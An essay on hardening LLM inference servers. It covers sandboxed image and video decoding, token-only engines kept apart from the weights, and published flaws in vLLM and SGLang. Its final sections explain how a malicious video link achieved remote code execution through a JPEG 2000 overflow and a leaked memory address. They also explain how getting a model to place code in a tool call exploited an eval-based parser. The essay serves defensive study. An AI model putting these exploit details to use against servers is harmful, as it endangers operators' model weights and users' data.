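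RLBox compiles a library to WebAssembly, a portable instruction format, and then translates the result into machine code that can't touch memory outside its assigned region or jump to unexpected places in the program. Slides for *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer*, the paper behind RLBox, show a JPEG library confined to a 16-megabyte range of addresses. The compiler adds a check before each memory access, and an address outside the range stops the program. The paper also describes sandboxing PNG and video decoders, so the technique extends to the files that inference servers receive.

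Mozilla expected that even an unknown flaw in one of the five libraries would pose no threat to Firefox, provided its engineers had built the sandbox correctly. It offered to pay researchers who could escape the sandbox without a flaw in the library. This shows Mozilla's confidence, but it is weaker evidence than the decade of attacks on Android.

Android has since begun to use the Rule of 2 to relax sandboxing. Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android 16 even better at streaming music* (2025) reports that Android 16 lets an audio codec run inside an app's own process if the codec is written in a memory-safe language. Google wanted to avoid the overhead of passing messages between processes. No codec on the reporter's phone used the option yet, but the policy suggests that a sandbox may be unnecessary for an image decoder written entirely in safe Rust.

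### A restricted process for image decoding

Chromium recommends a technique called normalization, in which a low-privilege process converts a complicated file into a format so simple that a privileged program can read it safely. The technique suits images well because a PNG or JPEG file has an intricate structure, but the decoded picture is only a block of numbers with a width and a height. An inference server could use it on the receipt photograph from the expenses app.

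The server's API process starts a small child program before any image arrives. The child loads its image library and then gives up its privileges. It runs under its own user account and has no access to the network, the GPU or the directory that contains the weights. The API process also clears the child's environment variables, the settings that programs inherit when they start, because operators often put credentials there. Limits on memory and processor time keep a hostile file from exhausting the machine.

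GNOME, the Linux desktop project, already ships something very similar for desktop programs. Its image library, glycin, starts each decoder with read-only access to the few files it needs, no direct network access and no inherited environment variables. It also caps the decoder's memory and permits only listed system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. In 2025, GNOME connected glycin to its older image-loading library, so existing applications could benefit without code changes (GNOME, 2025).

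When the receipt arrives, the parent sends the compressed file to the child through a socket. Suppose the photograph is 4,000 pixels wide and 3,000 high, with one byte each for red, green and blue. The child returns a short header with these dimensions, followed by 36 million bytes of pixels.

The parent has to treat this reply as hostile, since the picture may have taken over the child. It should accept only a fixed header layout and a short list of number types, check that the width and height are positive and below a limit, and compare the number of bytes received with an expected length that it calculates itself. It should also guard against overflow in that calculation. A header that declares 65,536 by 65,536 pixels describes about 4.3 billion pixels, but in 32-bit arithmetic the product wraps around to zero. A careless check would accept that as a very small picture, and later code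 might write far past the end of its buffer.

Shared memory avoids sending the pixels through a socket, but it lets a compromised child change the header after the parent has checked it, so the parent should copy the header into its own memory before checking it. Chromium requires the same precaution for structured messages that arrive through shared memory.

A compromised child can still return false pixels. If the child handles only one picture, this gains the attacker nothing, because the attacker could have sent a different picture instead. The child can also crash or hang, so the parent needs a time limit and should report a failed request when the child dies. This is better than decoding in the server process, where the same crash would interrupt everyone's requests.

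Audio works much the same way, with an array of samples in place of pixels. Video is harder, because a child process without a GPU device can't use the hardware decoding that NVIDIA's Dynamo relies on for H.264 and H.265. The operator has to choose between a software decoder in a tight sandbox and a hardware decoder with access to the GPU driver. Given the Pixel 9 exploit, the software decoder looks safer, although it uses more processor time.

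### Fetching pictures from the web

If the app sends a web address instead of a file, the server needs network access to download the picture. The decoder should have no network access, so the download should run in a separate process. Combining the two jobs would give the most fragile code in the system a way to send stolen data out.

An attacker who controls the server process could also bypass some existing protections. For example, vLLM checks its list of permitted domains in the server's own code, so the attacker can skip the check and open a connection to any address the firewall allows.

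A separate fetcher accepts an address, checks it, downloads bytes up to a set limit, and passes them to the decoder without interpreting them as an image. The fetcher still has to parse web traffic, but developers can write it in a memory-safe language, and operators can apply a firewall rule to its user account alone. The decoder receives the bytes without the address they came from.

Android arranges its media services this way. The extractor, which parses media file formats, is the least privileged service. According to Android's documentation, it can't read files directly and has to request the bytes from another process. Figma, which makes a web-based design tool, also fetches and renders in different sandboxes. *Figma — Server-side sandboxing* (2026), sysdesign-wiki's summary of the company's engineering posts, reports that Figma fetches images and link previews in small virtual machines.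 A separate program, RenderServer, turns users' design files into pictures.

### What each isolation tool restricts

Several tools can build these walls, and they protect different things.

| Tool | What it restricts | What an attacker inside can still attack |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user account and namespaces | Which files, processes and networks the parser can see | The kernel it shares with the server |
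| System-call filter (seccomp) | Which kernel functions the parser can call | The permitted functions and any files already open |
| WebAssembly or software fault isolation | Which memory the parser's code can touch within one process | Errors in the compiler, or in the code that reads the parser's results |
| gVisor | Direct contact with the host's kernel | gVisor itself and the host functions it relies on |
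| Small virtual machine, such as Firecracker | Access to anything outside the virtual machine | The software that runs the virtual machine |

Namespaces are a Linux feature that gives a process its own view of the system, for instance one with no network and hardly any files. They hide resources well but leave most of the kernel open to attack, so developers usually add a system-call filter. *Sandboxing and Workload Isolation*, from the hosting company Fly.io, lists ready-made tools for this, including Google's minijail and nsjail.

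Filters can be extremely strict. The digital-signage platform info-beamer's *Safe file format probing and thumbnail extraction* describes a seccomp mode that lets a program only read, write, exit and return from a signal. A decoder in this mode can't open a file, start another program or request more memory, so the developer has to set aside enough memory in advance. Ordinary libraries often need rearranging before they work under a strict filter. According to sysdesign-wiki, Figma's engineers moved every file-opening step in part of RenderServer ahead of the image processing, which let them confine that part with a filter alone.

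WebAssembly and software fault isolation are the only tools in the table that can protect weights in the same process as the parser. This makes them attractive for llama.cpp, where everything shares one process, and perhaps for grammar engines, which exchange data with the model at every token. Mozilla cautions that the approach doesn't suit libraries that share a lot of memory with the rest of the program, or libraries where even a modest slowdown is unacceptable.

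A restricted thread is a poor substitute for a restricted process. glycin-ng, an independent alternative to GNOME's library, decodes images in a thread inside the calling program and uses kernel features to limit the thread's access to files and system calls. But threads share memory, so a memory error in the decoder could still overwrite data belonging to an unrestricted thread. An inference server that decodes images this way would lose the main benefit of a separate process, which is keeping the decoder out of the memory that holds the weights.

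gVisor is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles system calls itself, so that fewer of them reach the real kernel. Where an operator puts it matters a good deal. In a demonstration by Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, the inference server Ollama runs inside gVisor, models included. This protects the host machine from the server. It does nothing to protect the weights from a parser, because both are on the same side of the wall. To protect the weights, an operator would have to put the parser in gVisor and leave the model outside.

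A small virtual machine has its own kernel, which gives it the strongest isolation in Figma's ranking but also the highest overhead. For image decoding on a typical server, a separate account, namespaces and a strict system call filter are a sensible starting point, since the decoder needs so little from the kernel. An operator whose weights would attract a well-funded attacker has reason to use gVisor or a virtual machine.

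### A new child for each picture, or a pool

Keeping a few child processes running and sending them one picture after another saves startup time, but it weakens the separation between users. Suppose an attacker's picture takes over one of these processes, and the next user's receipt goes to the same process. The attack code has no network access, but it can keep a copy of the receipt in memory. If the attacker then sends another picture that reaches the same process, the code can return the receipt's pixels as the result, and the attacker can ask the model to read out the text.

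Less serious bugs can also leak data through a pool. If a decoder mistakenly includes leftover memory in its output, a reused child process may return part of the previous user's picture, which a new child would not have in memory.

Version 3.1 of GNOME's glycin library started one process for every image file. The version 4 beta by default keeps one process for each type of decoder, lets it handle several requests in parallel, and ends it after 30 idle seconds. Sharing a process this way is reasonable on a desktop, where all the pictures belong to one person. On a public inference server, the operator should use a new child process for each request, or at least keep a separate pool for each customer.

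Starting new child processes need not be very slow. A small template process can load the image library once and then copy itself for each picture. The template never decodes anything, so every copy starts unaffected by earlier pictures.

### No inference server appears to ship one

As of December 2026, no widely used inference server appears to ship a restricted process for media decoding. vLLM's security guide covers download limits and permitted domains at length but doesn't mention a sandbox for decoders. The project already uses or recommends isolation for other purposes. An optional tool runs model-written code in a Docker container, though the container has network access by default. For some multi-machine deployments, the guide also suggests running the coordinating program and the workers under different user accounts to keep credentials from leaking between them.

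NVIDIA's Dynamo comes closest to this design. By default, in its simplest SGLang setup, its worker passes URLs to SGLang, which fetches and loads the media itself. NVIDIA's *Parallel Media Decoding* describes an option that moves this work into Dynamo's frontend, a separate program written in Rust. The frontend downloads and decodes images, then passes raw pixels to vLLM, SGLang or TensorRT-LLM. With vLLM and SGLang, it also decodes VP8 and VP9 video using a cut-down copy of FFmpeg, but it doesn't handle audio.

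NVIDIA built this option for speed, and its documentation describes no restrictions on the frontend's privileges. Fetching and decoding also run in the same process. The frontend passes JPEG files to libjpeg-turbo, a C library, unless the operator sets a variable that selects a Rust decoder. The default breaks the Rule of 2 by Chromium's definition, because a Rust program that passes hostile files to C code isn't memory-safe. Selecting the Rust decoder would be an easy improvement for anyone who already uses the option. NVIDIA's *Additional Media Decoders* does give a security reason for shipping so few decoders, which is to keep the range of accepted formats narrow.

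### GPU containers and Python libraries

The main practical objection is that inference servers are awkward to restrict. They need the GPU, and their containers often have loose settings. The example command in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* gives the container every GPU on the machine, turns off the labels that SELinux, a Linux security system, uses to separate containers, and passes in an access token as an environment variable. An image decoder in that container inherits all three. Container software also commonly forbids programs from creating new namespaces, so a parsing process started inside the container may not be able to use the most convenient sandboxing tools.

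Python complicates starting a separate process. vLLM's *Python Multiprocessing* explains that the fastest method, copying the running process, is incompatible with libraries that use threads. Starting a new Python process is slower but works with more libraries, so vLLM's own command uses that method. However, it can cause trouble when another program uses vLLM as a library.

These difficulties mostly concern the server as a whole, and an image decoder needs very little of it. The decoder can be a small separate program that loads only an image library, with no PyTorch, GPU or access token. It can avoid threads, so fast copying works again. On Linux, a process can also apply a system-call filter to itself without special privileges, even in a container that forbids new namespaces. An operator who wants more isolation can run the decoder in a second container on the same machine, with no GPU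 and stricter settings.

Dynamo shows that image decoding can be separated from the model's own code. Each vision model needs its own resizing and preparation steps, but Dynamo keeps these in the inference server, where they start from the decoded pixels. Three servers already accept images as decoded pixels, so the interface that a sandbox needs exists.

Even code that needs the GPU can run under some restriction. Figma's RenderServer uses the GPU to draw files that strangers upload, and sysdesign-wiki reports that Figma runs it in nsjail with separate namespaces for users, processes, files and the network. The GPU driver stays exposed, and a flaw in it could let an attacker escape the sandbox, much as the video driver did on the Pixel 9. An image decoder doesn't need the GPU, so its developer can run it in a sandbox without GPU access.

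## The case for parsing on a separate machine without the weights

A sandboxed parser still shares a kernel with the process that holds the weights. Google's researchers escaped from the Pixel 9's media sandbox through a kernel driver, and an attacker who did the same on an inference server could then read the weights. If the parser runs on another machine, an escape gives the attacker control of only that machine, which needs neither a GPU nor a copy of the weights. The attacker would still have to break into the inference server over the network, through the few kinds of message it accepts.

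A model reads and writes token numbers, so in principle the parsing machine can send the inference server a list of whole numbers and get another list back. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, every valid entry lies between 0 and 99,999, and the server can check each one with a simple comparison. An inference server that leaves all text handling to another service is called a token-in/token-out engine.

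### One question, two servers

In 2026 vLLM offers both halves of such a system. vLLM's *Derenderer APIs* describes three steps for handling a request. First, a render server without a GPU turns the request into token numbers. The engine then generates the token numbers of the answer. In the last step, which vLLM calls derendering, the render server turns these into a finished response by detokenizing them, parsing tool calls and separating the model's reasoning from its answer.

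The operator starts the render server with `vllm launch render` and the engine with `vllm serve` and the `--tokens-only` option. NickLucche (2025), who proposed the option, explains that it stops the engine from loading a tokenizer and from converting output to text. In vLLM's code, the render server runs no inference and never allocates a key-value cache. It needs the model's tokenizer, chat template and configuration, but the operator can leave the weight files off its disk.

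vLLM's example puts the question "What is 2+2?" to a small Llama model and allows an answer of up to 32 tokens. A short script makes three HTTP calls and carries the data between the servers.

| Step | Server | Data in | Data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Render | Render server | Model name, the question as text, the 32-token limit | Token numbers of the full prompt, sampling settings |
| Generate | Engine | The render server's output, unchanged | Token numbers of the answer, the reason it ended |
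| Derender | Render server | The engine's output, the prompt's token numbers and their count, the original chat request | An ordinary chat response with the answer as text |

NickLucche gives a sample of an engine's output, from a different model and question. It consists mainly of sixteen numbers, starting with 785, 7513 and 9145. Together, the sixteen decode to a statement that the European Union has 27 member states. The digits 2 and 7 each have their own number, and the last number, 151645, marks the end of the model's turn.

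The derender step needs the original request because the parsers use it. In the expenses app, the tool-call parser has to check that the request defined a currency converter. The reasoning parser looks back through the prompt because some chat templates end by opening a reasoning block that the model then continues. Even the detokenizer reads the last few prompt tokens, because with some tokenizers the answer would otherwise lose its leading space.

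The render server also needs the same parser settings that an ordinary vLLM server would use for the model. A mismatch causes no error, but the parser divides the output differently, so private reasoning could end up in the visible answer, or a tool call could arrive as plain text that the app ignores.

When an answer streams, the caller sends each new piece to the render server along with a record of the stream so far, so the overhead grows with the length of the answer. The server keeps no state between calls. This helps security because an operator can replace a render server at any moment, which removes any attacker who has taken it over, and the next call can go to a new one.

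The record comes from outside, however, so it is another untrusted input. vLLM restricts it to plain JSON data, which avoids formats such as Python's pickle that can run code when loaded. The code also rejects any decoding window longer than 1,024 token numbers, a limit far above what a genuine stream needs.

### A design for scaling, with security left to the operator

vLLM does not present any of this as a security boundary. vLLM's *Renderer APIs* lists three aims: running the front end without a GPU, letting other projects reuse vLLM's preprocessing without the full engine, and making the engine a pure token service.

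One of the projects it names is llm-d, which coordinates inference servers across a cluster. In *Disaggregated Tokenization*, Ayoub of IBM Research explains why llm-d's router needs a prompt's tokens before it chooses an engine. An engine that has already processed the beginning of the prompt can reuse the result, and the router needs the tokens to find that engine. Ayoub also wants to scale preprocessing separately from the model, but doesn't mention security. llm-d plans to run the renderer as a sidecar, a helper program placed beside another one. If the sidecar is placed beside the engine, the parser runs on the same machine as the weights.

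The same caution applies to vLLM's own commands. The example runs both servers on one computer, on ports 8100 and 8200, so an operator who copies it gets separate processes but not a separate machine. An ordinary `vllm serve` can also host the render and derender endpoints itself if the operator turns on `--enable-scale-out`.

A tokens-only engine's network interface handles more than "token-in/token-out" traffic. It also offers `/abort_requests`, an endpoint for cancelling work in progress. If the operator sets an API key, the key protects `/inference/v1/generate`, the endpoint that accepts token numbers, but according to vLLM's security guide, it doesn't protect `/abort_requests`.

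That endpoint exists because of stop strings, pieces of text that end the answer as soon as the model writes them. A tokens-only engine handles only tokens, so another machine has to check the text for stop strings and signal the engine to stop. The caller must supply the ID of the request to cancel. In NickLucche's sample, the ID has 32 hexadecimal digits, which an outsider would struggle to guess, but someone who can read unencrypted traffic between the two machines could get the ID from it.

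Other open endpoints are more worrying. According to the guide, the endpoints that need no key on any server that generates text include `/pause`, which halts generation for everybody, and `/update_weights`, which can alter the model's behaviour. The guide makes no exception for tokens-only engines. A firewall usually filters by address and port, so a rule that lets the render server contact the engine also opens these endpoints to anyone who has taken over the render server. An operator who wants to block that access should put the engine behind a proxy that passes only generation and cancellation requests.

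A project member reviewing NickLucche's proposal asked whether the new endpoint was meant for end users or for internal infrastructure. NickLucche expected it mostly to serve larger infrastructure but hadn't decided, and the reviewer thought exposing it didn't seem harmful. That view is reasonable for a public text-generation API, but less reassuring for an operator who relies on the engine's port as the last barrier around the weights.

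Some settings can also move text handling back to the engine's machine. Streaming derender rejects requests with stop strings because it can't take back text it has already sent, so vLLM directs users to an output mode in which the engine's own server produces the text. For some tool-call parsers, vLLM recommends a mode that parses the engine's own text. Both are sensible fixes for correctness, but they undo part of the separation. To preserve it, an operator could use stop tokens instead of stop strings, or wait for the complete answer before derendering it.

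### What doesn't fit in a list of tokens

Pictures are the hardest input to parse on a separate machine. A vision model's prompt contains placeholder tokens where a picture belongs, and the server replaces them with embeddings, which are vectors that the model's vision encoder computes from the pixels. The placeholders don't encode the picture's content, so the engine also needs the picture in some other form. If the engine receives the compressed file, the image decoder still has to run on the machine with the weights, so the separate machine brings no benefit for pictures. The engine could instead receive processed pixels or the finished embeddings.

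In an earlier version of vLLM's code, the render server passed on only a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) and the positions of the placeholders for each picture. According to a note in the code, this was phase 1, and phase 2 would add the processed data so that the engine's side would not have to process the picture again. In phase 1, both machines would therefore handle the same hostile file. An operator should check what the installed version sends before relying on a render server to keep image decoders away from the weights.

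Even the hash may not be trustworthy, and the engine may use it to look up a stored result. vLLM already warns about a similar problem with identifiers that clients choose for their own media. If two callers give the same identifier to different pictures, the server uses the first picture to arrive for both, and the later caller gets an answer about someone else's picture. A compromised render server could probably cause the same error by sending false hashes, unless the engine computes its own from the processed data.

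The format that carries embeddings can be dangerous even though embeddings are only numbers. OSV's *CVE-2026-73557* describes a flaw in how vLLM checked prompt embeddings from clients, in versions from 0.20.2rc0 until 0.26.0. Each check switched on a validation setting for the whole process, examined the data, and then restored the previous setting. When one request contained several embeddings, vLLM checked them in parallel, so one check could turn validation off while another still needed it. A malformed sparse array could then reach the code that expands it. The flaw affected only servers that accepted prompt embeddings.

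The array format caused the problem here, because the receiver of a sparse array has to trust or verify the position of every value. The receiver would have much less to verify if the array were dense, with a fixed number type and a shape it could check against the array's length. The pixel format for a sandboxed decoder follows the same principle, and it works equally well across a network.

Part of a request consists of instructions to the engine. In vLLM's token interface, every request includes sampling settings along with its token numbers. These settings control things like the maximum length of the answer, how randomly the model chooses words, and how many alternative answers it writes. If a server offers several adapters (small sets of extra weights that adjust the model for a task or customer), the request must also specify one. Output grammars go to the engine too, because it has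 to apply them at every token.

Most of these settings are short numbers or names, so the engine's side can check them against fixed limits. A JSON schema is more complex, so an engine that otherwise takes only tokens still runs a parser on hostile input if it accepts schemas. In some configurations, that parser runs alongside the weights.

### Separate encoder workers in Dynamo

NVIDIA's Dynamo can move the vision encoder itself to another machine. NVIDIA's *Encoder Disaggregation* describes an encode worker that processes the media, runs the vision encoder, and sends embeddings to the workers that run the language model. An operator might put the encoder on smaller GPUs and keep the large ones for the language model. NVIDIA gives only performance reasons for this. Encode workers can scale with the number of pictures, and the other workers have more free GPU memory.

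The arrangement still limits what an attacker can steal. Someone who takes over the image decoder can reach the vision encoder's weights and other users' pictures, but not the language model. The vision encoder is usually much smaller than the language model, and a thief who copied it would not have a working chatbot. This protection is lost if the operator downloads the complete model to every machine for convenience, because the language model is then on the encode worker's disk too.

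| Arrangement | Where the decoder runs | Weights on that machine |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM server | API server process | The whole model, or a share of it |
| vLLM render server that sends processed pictures (planned) | Machine without a GPU | None |
| Dynamo encode worker on its own machine, pictures | Beside the vision encoder | Vision encoder |
| Dynamo with vLLM, video | Worker that runs the language model | Language model |

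Support for a separate encode worker varies by framework. In vLLM, the worker handles only images, so it doesn't help with video. TensorRT-LLM allows a separate encode worker only if prompt processing and answer generation also run in separate workers. SGLang allows one whether those two stages run together or separately.

The embeddings travel through NIXL, NVIDIA's transfer library, which can use remote direct memory access (RDMA). With RDMA, one machine's network card reads or writes chosen regions of another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. This is fast, but it connects the encode worker more directly to the language model's machine than an HTTP request would. The operator should make sure the shared regions hold only embeddings, and that the receiving side checks the embeddings' size and number type before using them.

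A decoder on a machine with no GPU keeps attackers further from the weights than one on an encode worker, which needs a GPU and its driver and holds some weights that could be stolen. But an encode worker sends embeddings that the language model can use directly, so the language model's worker doesn't need to handle the picture, as it still would with a render server alone.

### When valid requests break the engine

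The main objection to parsing on a separate machine is that a token-in/token-out engine still has flaws, and attackers can reach some of them with valid requests. The best evidence comes from *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces GRIEF, a tool that looks for flaws that appear only when several requests overlap.

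Unlike an ordinary fuzzer, GRIEF sends only well-formed requests. It follows a timed script, which it varies by shifting the timing of requests, adding or removing requests, cancelling some halfway, disconnecting clients, and splicing pieces of different scripts together. It monitors the server for crashes, long delays, corrupted answers, and odd behaviour in the key-value cache. If a script seems to cause a problem, GRIEF replays it under controlled conditions.

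Language models complicate the replay, because small rounding differences can change an answer without any flaw in the server. GRIEF finds the first token at which the original answer and the replay differ, and compares how likely the model considered each one during the replay:

Δ = log-probability of the replay's token − log-probability of the original token

GRIEF dismisses the difference as a close call if the original token was among the most likely candidates and Δ is below a set tolerance. Suppose the replay gave the two tokens probabilities of 50% and 49%. Their log-probabilities would be about −0.69 and −0.71, so Δ would be about 0.02. With probabilities of 90% and 1%, Δ would be about 4.5, and rounding would be a poor explanation for the difference.

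Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a very small model to get through many scripts. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of which the engines' developers confirmed, and two entries in CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws. Their breakdown by type includes all 10 confirmed flaws but only 13 of the 15 potential vulnerabilities, and they don't account for the other two.

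| Type of failure | Total | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted state or broken isolation between requests | 7 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown of other requests | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 13 | 8 | 5 | 10 |

In the most dramatic result, a single attacker slowed a vLLM server for its other clients. With eight clients sending ordinary requests, the median time to first token was 12.1 milliseconds. The attacker then kept one valid request in progress at a time for 47 minutes. During that period, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. Zhao and colleagues put the increase at 1,361-fold, though the two medians give about 1,550-fold. The server reported no error, and its speed returned to normal when the attacker stopped.

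The attacker's request caused the delay by adding processor work to every step of generation, not by creating long queues. The operating system kept suspending the engine core, which every request depends on, and the GPU was idle at times while the other users waited.

The researchers withheld the exact details, but Zyz3366 (2026), in *vllm-project vllm 0.19.0 Denial of Service*, describes what appears to be the same flaw and traces it to two sampling settings, the number of answers per prompt and the number of candidate tokens whose probabilities the server returns. vLLM limits both, but values within its limits can still starve other users of resources. The default limit on answers is 16,384 per request, and the vLLM project suggests 64 or 128 for public servers. Most chat apps need one answer and no probabilities, so a proxy in front of the engine could set far stricter limits.

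GRIEF found the crash in about two minutes. It affects SGLang servers that offer several adapters, but not servers that run a model without adapters. SGLang limits how many adapters one batch of requests may use, but under a particular burst of traffic its scheduler failed to track which adapters it had loaded. A batch then failed a built-in check and the server process ended. The script contained 53 events, each valid on its own, and crashed a fresh server in roughly ten seconds.

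### A disputed case of corrupted answers

The seven isolation failures would be the most serious for privacy, but the published evidence for the main example is contested. Zhao and colleagues gave a model a school arithmetic problem about baby clothes: 24 outfits from a friend, twice as many from a party, and 15 from a grandmother. When the problem ran alone, the model correctly answered 87. When a trigger request ran at the same time, it consistently answered 63 over ten trials, leaving out the friend's 24. An ordinary request running alongside had no such effect. The researchers attribute the error to old data in vLLM's key-value cache.

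The flaw became CVE-2026-7141 in April 2026, and MITRE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) gave it a medium score of 6.3 out of 10. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026), updated in October, marks it as disputed and lowers the score to 2.9. The proposed patch did not fix the problem. A third party suggests that vLLM was merely grouping requests differently, which changes the order of calculations and therefore the rounding. vLLM has a setting that prevents the grouping from affecting answers.

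GRIEF's rule for close calls is meant to exclude this, which supports the researchers' case, but two details count against it. The wrong answers stayed identical to the last bit when the researchers replaced the trigger with unrelated text, whereas data leaked from the trigger should have changed with it. The two published solutions also first differ where one has "24 times 2" and the other "24 multiplied by 2", the kind of close choice that rounding can change. The remaining isolation failures may well be genuine, but this example doesn't show that one user's data reached another.

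A later flaw shows that such leaks do happen. OSV's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) describes an integer overflow in GPU code that vLLM used before version 0.27.0. The code found each token's data by multiplying the token's place in the batch by twice the width of a layer. If the width is 16,384, each token takes up 32,768 positions. For token number 131,072, the product is exactly 2³², which wraps around to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the code reads the data of the batch's first token. That token may belong to another user, and part or all of that user's result could be copied into a stranger's answer.

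This leak involved no parser. Even a perfectly secure render server would have passed the tokens along, and the leak would still have occurred on the engine. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-73558* (2026) rates the attack as difficult and the loss of confidentiality as high.

### Text that spells a placeholder

CVE-2026-44222 is closer to the border between parser and engine. In vLLM from version 0.6.1 until the fix in 0.20.0, if a user typed the name of a vision model's image placeholder token without attaching an image, the tokenizer produced the real token. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3409* (2026), the code that computes token positions then counted an image, looked for its dimensions in an empty list, and failed.

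The error began in the tokenizer, in the API server process, but the failure occurred in the code that runs the model. A single message could trigger it. In some deployments the worker exited, and capacity stayed reduced until somebody restarted the worker. Pengyu Ding and Ziteng Xu of Ant Group reported the flaw and reproduced it with a Qwen vision model.

A separate parsing machine would not have prevented the crash, because the render server would have made the same conversion and sent the same numbers. An attacker in control of the render server would not need the tokenizer's error, since they could put the placeholder's number in the list directly. A range check would not catch this, because every number in the list is within the vocabulary. The engine itself also has to check that the placeholders match the pictures that came with them, since the render server may be compromised.

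### Outages and leaks, but no reported code execution

None of these flaws is known to have let an attacker run code. OSV's *CVE-2026-9540* (2026), on the slowdown, and OSV's *CVE-2026-10300* (2026), on the SGLang crash, list effects on availability only. The listed effects of the placeholder flaw are also limited to availability. The GPU overflow exposed data. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7141* calls the disputed cache flaw "RCE" (remote code execution) in its title, but its description concerns old data in the cache and gives no route to running code.

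This is largely because the adapter check and the empty list were both in memory-safe Python, so the code stopped with an error. The operator loses money and customers in such an outage, but the weights don't leave the machine.

GPU code has no such protection, and it calculates memory addresses from the number and length of requests, which clients influence. A similar overflow in code that writes to memory instead of reading it could be worse than a leak. GRIEF's sixteen hours of testing can't rule that out, particularly because the tests looked for disrupted service and corrupted answers and did not try to turn crashes into working attacks.

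Still, an attacker who can send only token numbers and a few bounded settings probably has a much harder job than one who can send a video file, provided the proxy keeps the engine's control endpoints closed and pictures arrive already decoded. Attacking through tokens requires finding an engine flaw that whole numbers can trigger, then making those numbers produce useful machine code or addresses after the model has processed them.

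## What known parser flaws have let attackers do

Security researchers have published at least one complete attack that uses a malicious video file to take control of a vLLM server. Flaws in a tool-call parser and in chat-template code could give attackers the same control more simply. Many other parser flaws are known only to crash a server, exhaust its memory or make it contact machines that outsiders can't reach. The case for moving parsers out of the server rests mainly on the serious flaws, and depends on what each one gave an attacker and in which process.

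### From a video link to commands on the server

The best-documented case is CVE-2026-22778, which became public on February 2, 2026. According to OSV's *vLLM has RCE In Video Processing* (2026), an attacker could run commands on the server by sending vLLM a link to a malicious video. The attack combined an overflow in a video decoder with an error message that revealed information it should not have.

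The overflow was in a decoder for JPEG 2000, a still-image format that some videos use for their frames. These frames can store brightness and colour separately. The brightness plane, called Y, has one value for every pixel. The two colour planes, U and V, have half the width and half the height, so each takes up a quarter of the space. A table in the file assigns the channels to planes, and the decoder obeyed this table even when it sent the full-size brightness data to the buffer for a colour plane. For a frame W pixels wide and H pixels high, with one byte per value, the excess is:

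overflow = W × H − (W/2 × H/2) = 0.75 × W × H

For a frame of 150 by 64 pixels, the decoder wrote 9,600 bytes into a 2,400-byte buffer. The extra 7,200 bytes overwrote whatever the program had stored next to the buffer.

Programs often use this part of memory to store the addresses of functions they will call later. An attacker who replaces one of these addresses can redirect the program, but has to know where useful code is. Operating systems load code at random addresses to make its location hard to guess.

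vLLM's error handling undid most of that protection. When a client sent a file that was not a valid image, the Python imaging library PIL raised an error containing the memory address of the object it had failed to read. vLLM returned this message to the client. The system's C library sat at a fairly predictable distance from that object. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the leak cut the number of guesses from 4 billion to about eight. The message thus gave away roughly 29 of the 32 bits that randomization had hidden. JFrog's FFmpeg exploit worked reliably only with randomization switched off, but against vLLM an attacker could get around it from outside.

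The flaw affected vLLM versions from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1, and only on servers running a model that accepts video. vLLM requires no credentials by default, and setting an API key didn't stop the attack, which also worked through the unprotected `/invocations` endpoint. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 and lists three Red Hat AI products that it could affect. Red Hat had no workaround that met its standards. According to OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk*, the fix removed memory addresses from error messages and moved vLLM to a newer version of its video library, OpenCV.

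According to the advisory, the video passes from the chat request through vLLM's media loader into OpenCV. The media loader runs in the API server process, which has no weights in memory. This separation gives the weights only limited protection, because the attack lets an attacker run operating-system commands with all the rights of the server's account. Red Hat describes the result as full compromise of the system.

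MITRE's *Remote code execution via Heap Buffer Overflow in FFmpeg JPEG2000* (2025) publicly described the decoder bug on September 9, 2025, nearly five months before the vLLM advisory. It gives the bug a score of 7.2 and rates an attack as highly complex. In vLLM, combining the same overflow with the address leak made the attack low-complexity and raised the score to 9.8, so an operator who had read only the FFmpeg entry would have underestimated the danger.

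Updating the operating system would not have removed the bug from vLLM, because the faulty FFmpeg 5.1 came bundled with OpenCV. Ubuntu considered the FFmpeg fix too intrusive to add to three of its older long-term releases (*CVE-2025-9951*, 2025).

Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks when the vLLM flaw became public. It expected attempts soon, because the advisory contained enough detail to reproduce the flaw.

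### Model output and templates that ran as code

An attacker can exploit a server without corrupting memory if the server runs text as code. Suppose the developer of the expenses app defines a currency converter with a parameter called "amounts" and forgets to specify its type. The model writes `[12.50, 3.20]`, and the tool-call parser has to determine whether that is text or a list of two numbers. vLLM's parser for the Qwen3-Coder models handled such cases with `eval`, a function that runs its input as Python code. `eval` turns `[12.50, 3.20]` into a list, but it will also run a harmful command.

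CVE-2025-9141 affected vLLM versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1. According to OSV's *vLLM has remote code execution vulnerability in the tool call parser* (2026), a user could run any code on the server by getting the model to pass that code as an argument to a tool call. This worked only if the operator had enabled tool calling and selected the Qwen3-Coder parser, and the parameter had no recognized type. Tool definitions normally arrive with the request, so a hostile client could define such a parameter itself. If an honest developer had left out a type, someone who only supplied a document might also have been able to exploit the flaw, but only by getting the model to copy their text into the call.

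Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw important rather than critical because the attacker needs valid login credentials. That is an obstacle only where the operator requires credentials. No Red Hat product ever contained the flaw.

The parser was written in Python, so Chromium's Rule of 2 would have allowed it to run with high privilege. The flaw came from treating data as code rather than from mishandling memory. Isolation would have helped, because a tool-call parser doesn't need to start programs or open files. The parser runs in the API server process, as does vLLM's media loader.

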